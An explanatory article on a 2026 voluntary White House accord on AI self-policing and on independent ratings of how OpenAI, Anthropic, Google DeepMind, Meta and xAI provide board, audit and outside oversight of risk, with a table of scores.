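On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

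The committee is the easier part for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both already have one that deals with safety. Zuckerberg could still replace the committee's members at Meta, and Musk could do the same at xAI.

The auditor could make more difference because it would give OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees a source of information other than the company they supervise. It could also have examined the tests that OpenAI resumed on 7 July. Its effect would depend largely on whether it reports to the directors or the executives, and on who can dismiss it.

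In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society, and 98% agreed that developers should commission third-party audits of their models. Auditing a model's dangers is different from auditing a company's controls, and a company could pass an audit of its controls while releasing a model that would fail an audit of its dangers.

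### How independent raters score board oversight

The most detailed independent ratings of developers' safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a research organisation. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each developer a percentage on each criterion and published a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each score.

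Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores below are the most relevant to control by a board.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance as a whole | 35% | 49% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
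| Executive responsible for risk | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

OpenAI scored 90% on the board committee criterion because its framework lets the Safety and Security Committee demand reports and review executives' decisions, and lets the board reverse those decisions. The South Korean company Naver was the only other developer to score 90%. Anthropic did well on outside oversight because of the Trust's advisory role. The three developers controlled by a parent company or a founder scored poorly on nearly every criterion, which is some evidence that companies with a mission structure at least write down more about who supervises whom.

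The ratings measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's actions may not match its documented commitments, and that the scores reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic, for example, received its 75% for an external audit that covered only whether the company had followed its own procedures. Some of the scoring required judgment, so a difference of a few points means little, but the gap between 90% and 25% is too large for judgment to explain.

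OpenAI's 90% rating illustrates the difference between promising oversight and exercising it. The framework the raters read already gave the committee wide powers of review, but those powers did not prevent the Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026.

Several scores are now out of date because the raters quoted an Anthropic policy from before version 3.0. In a new assessment, raters would probably credit Anthropic for its board's safety and risk committee and for the Trust's power to approve some decisions, but they would also have to account for the missing pledge.
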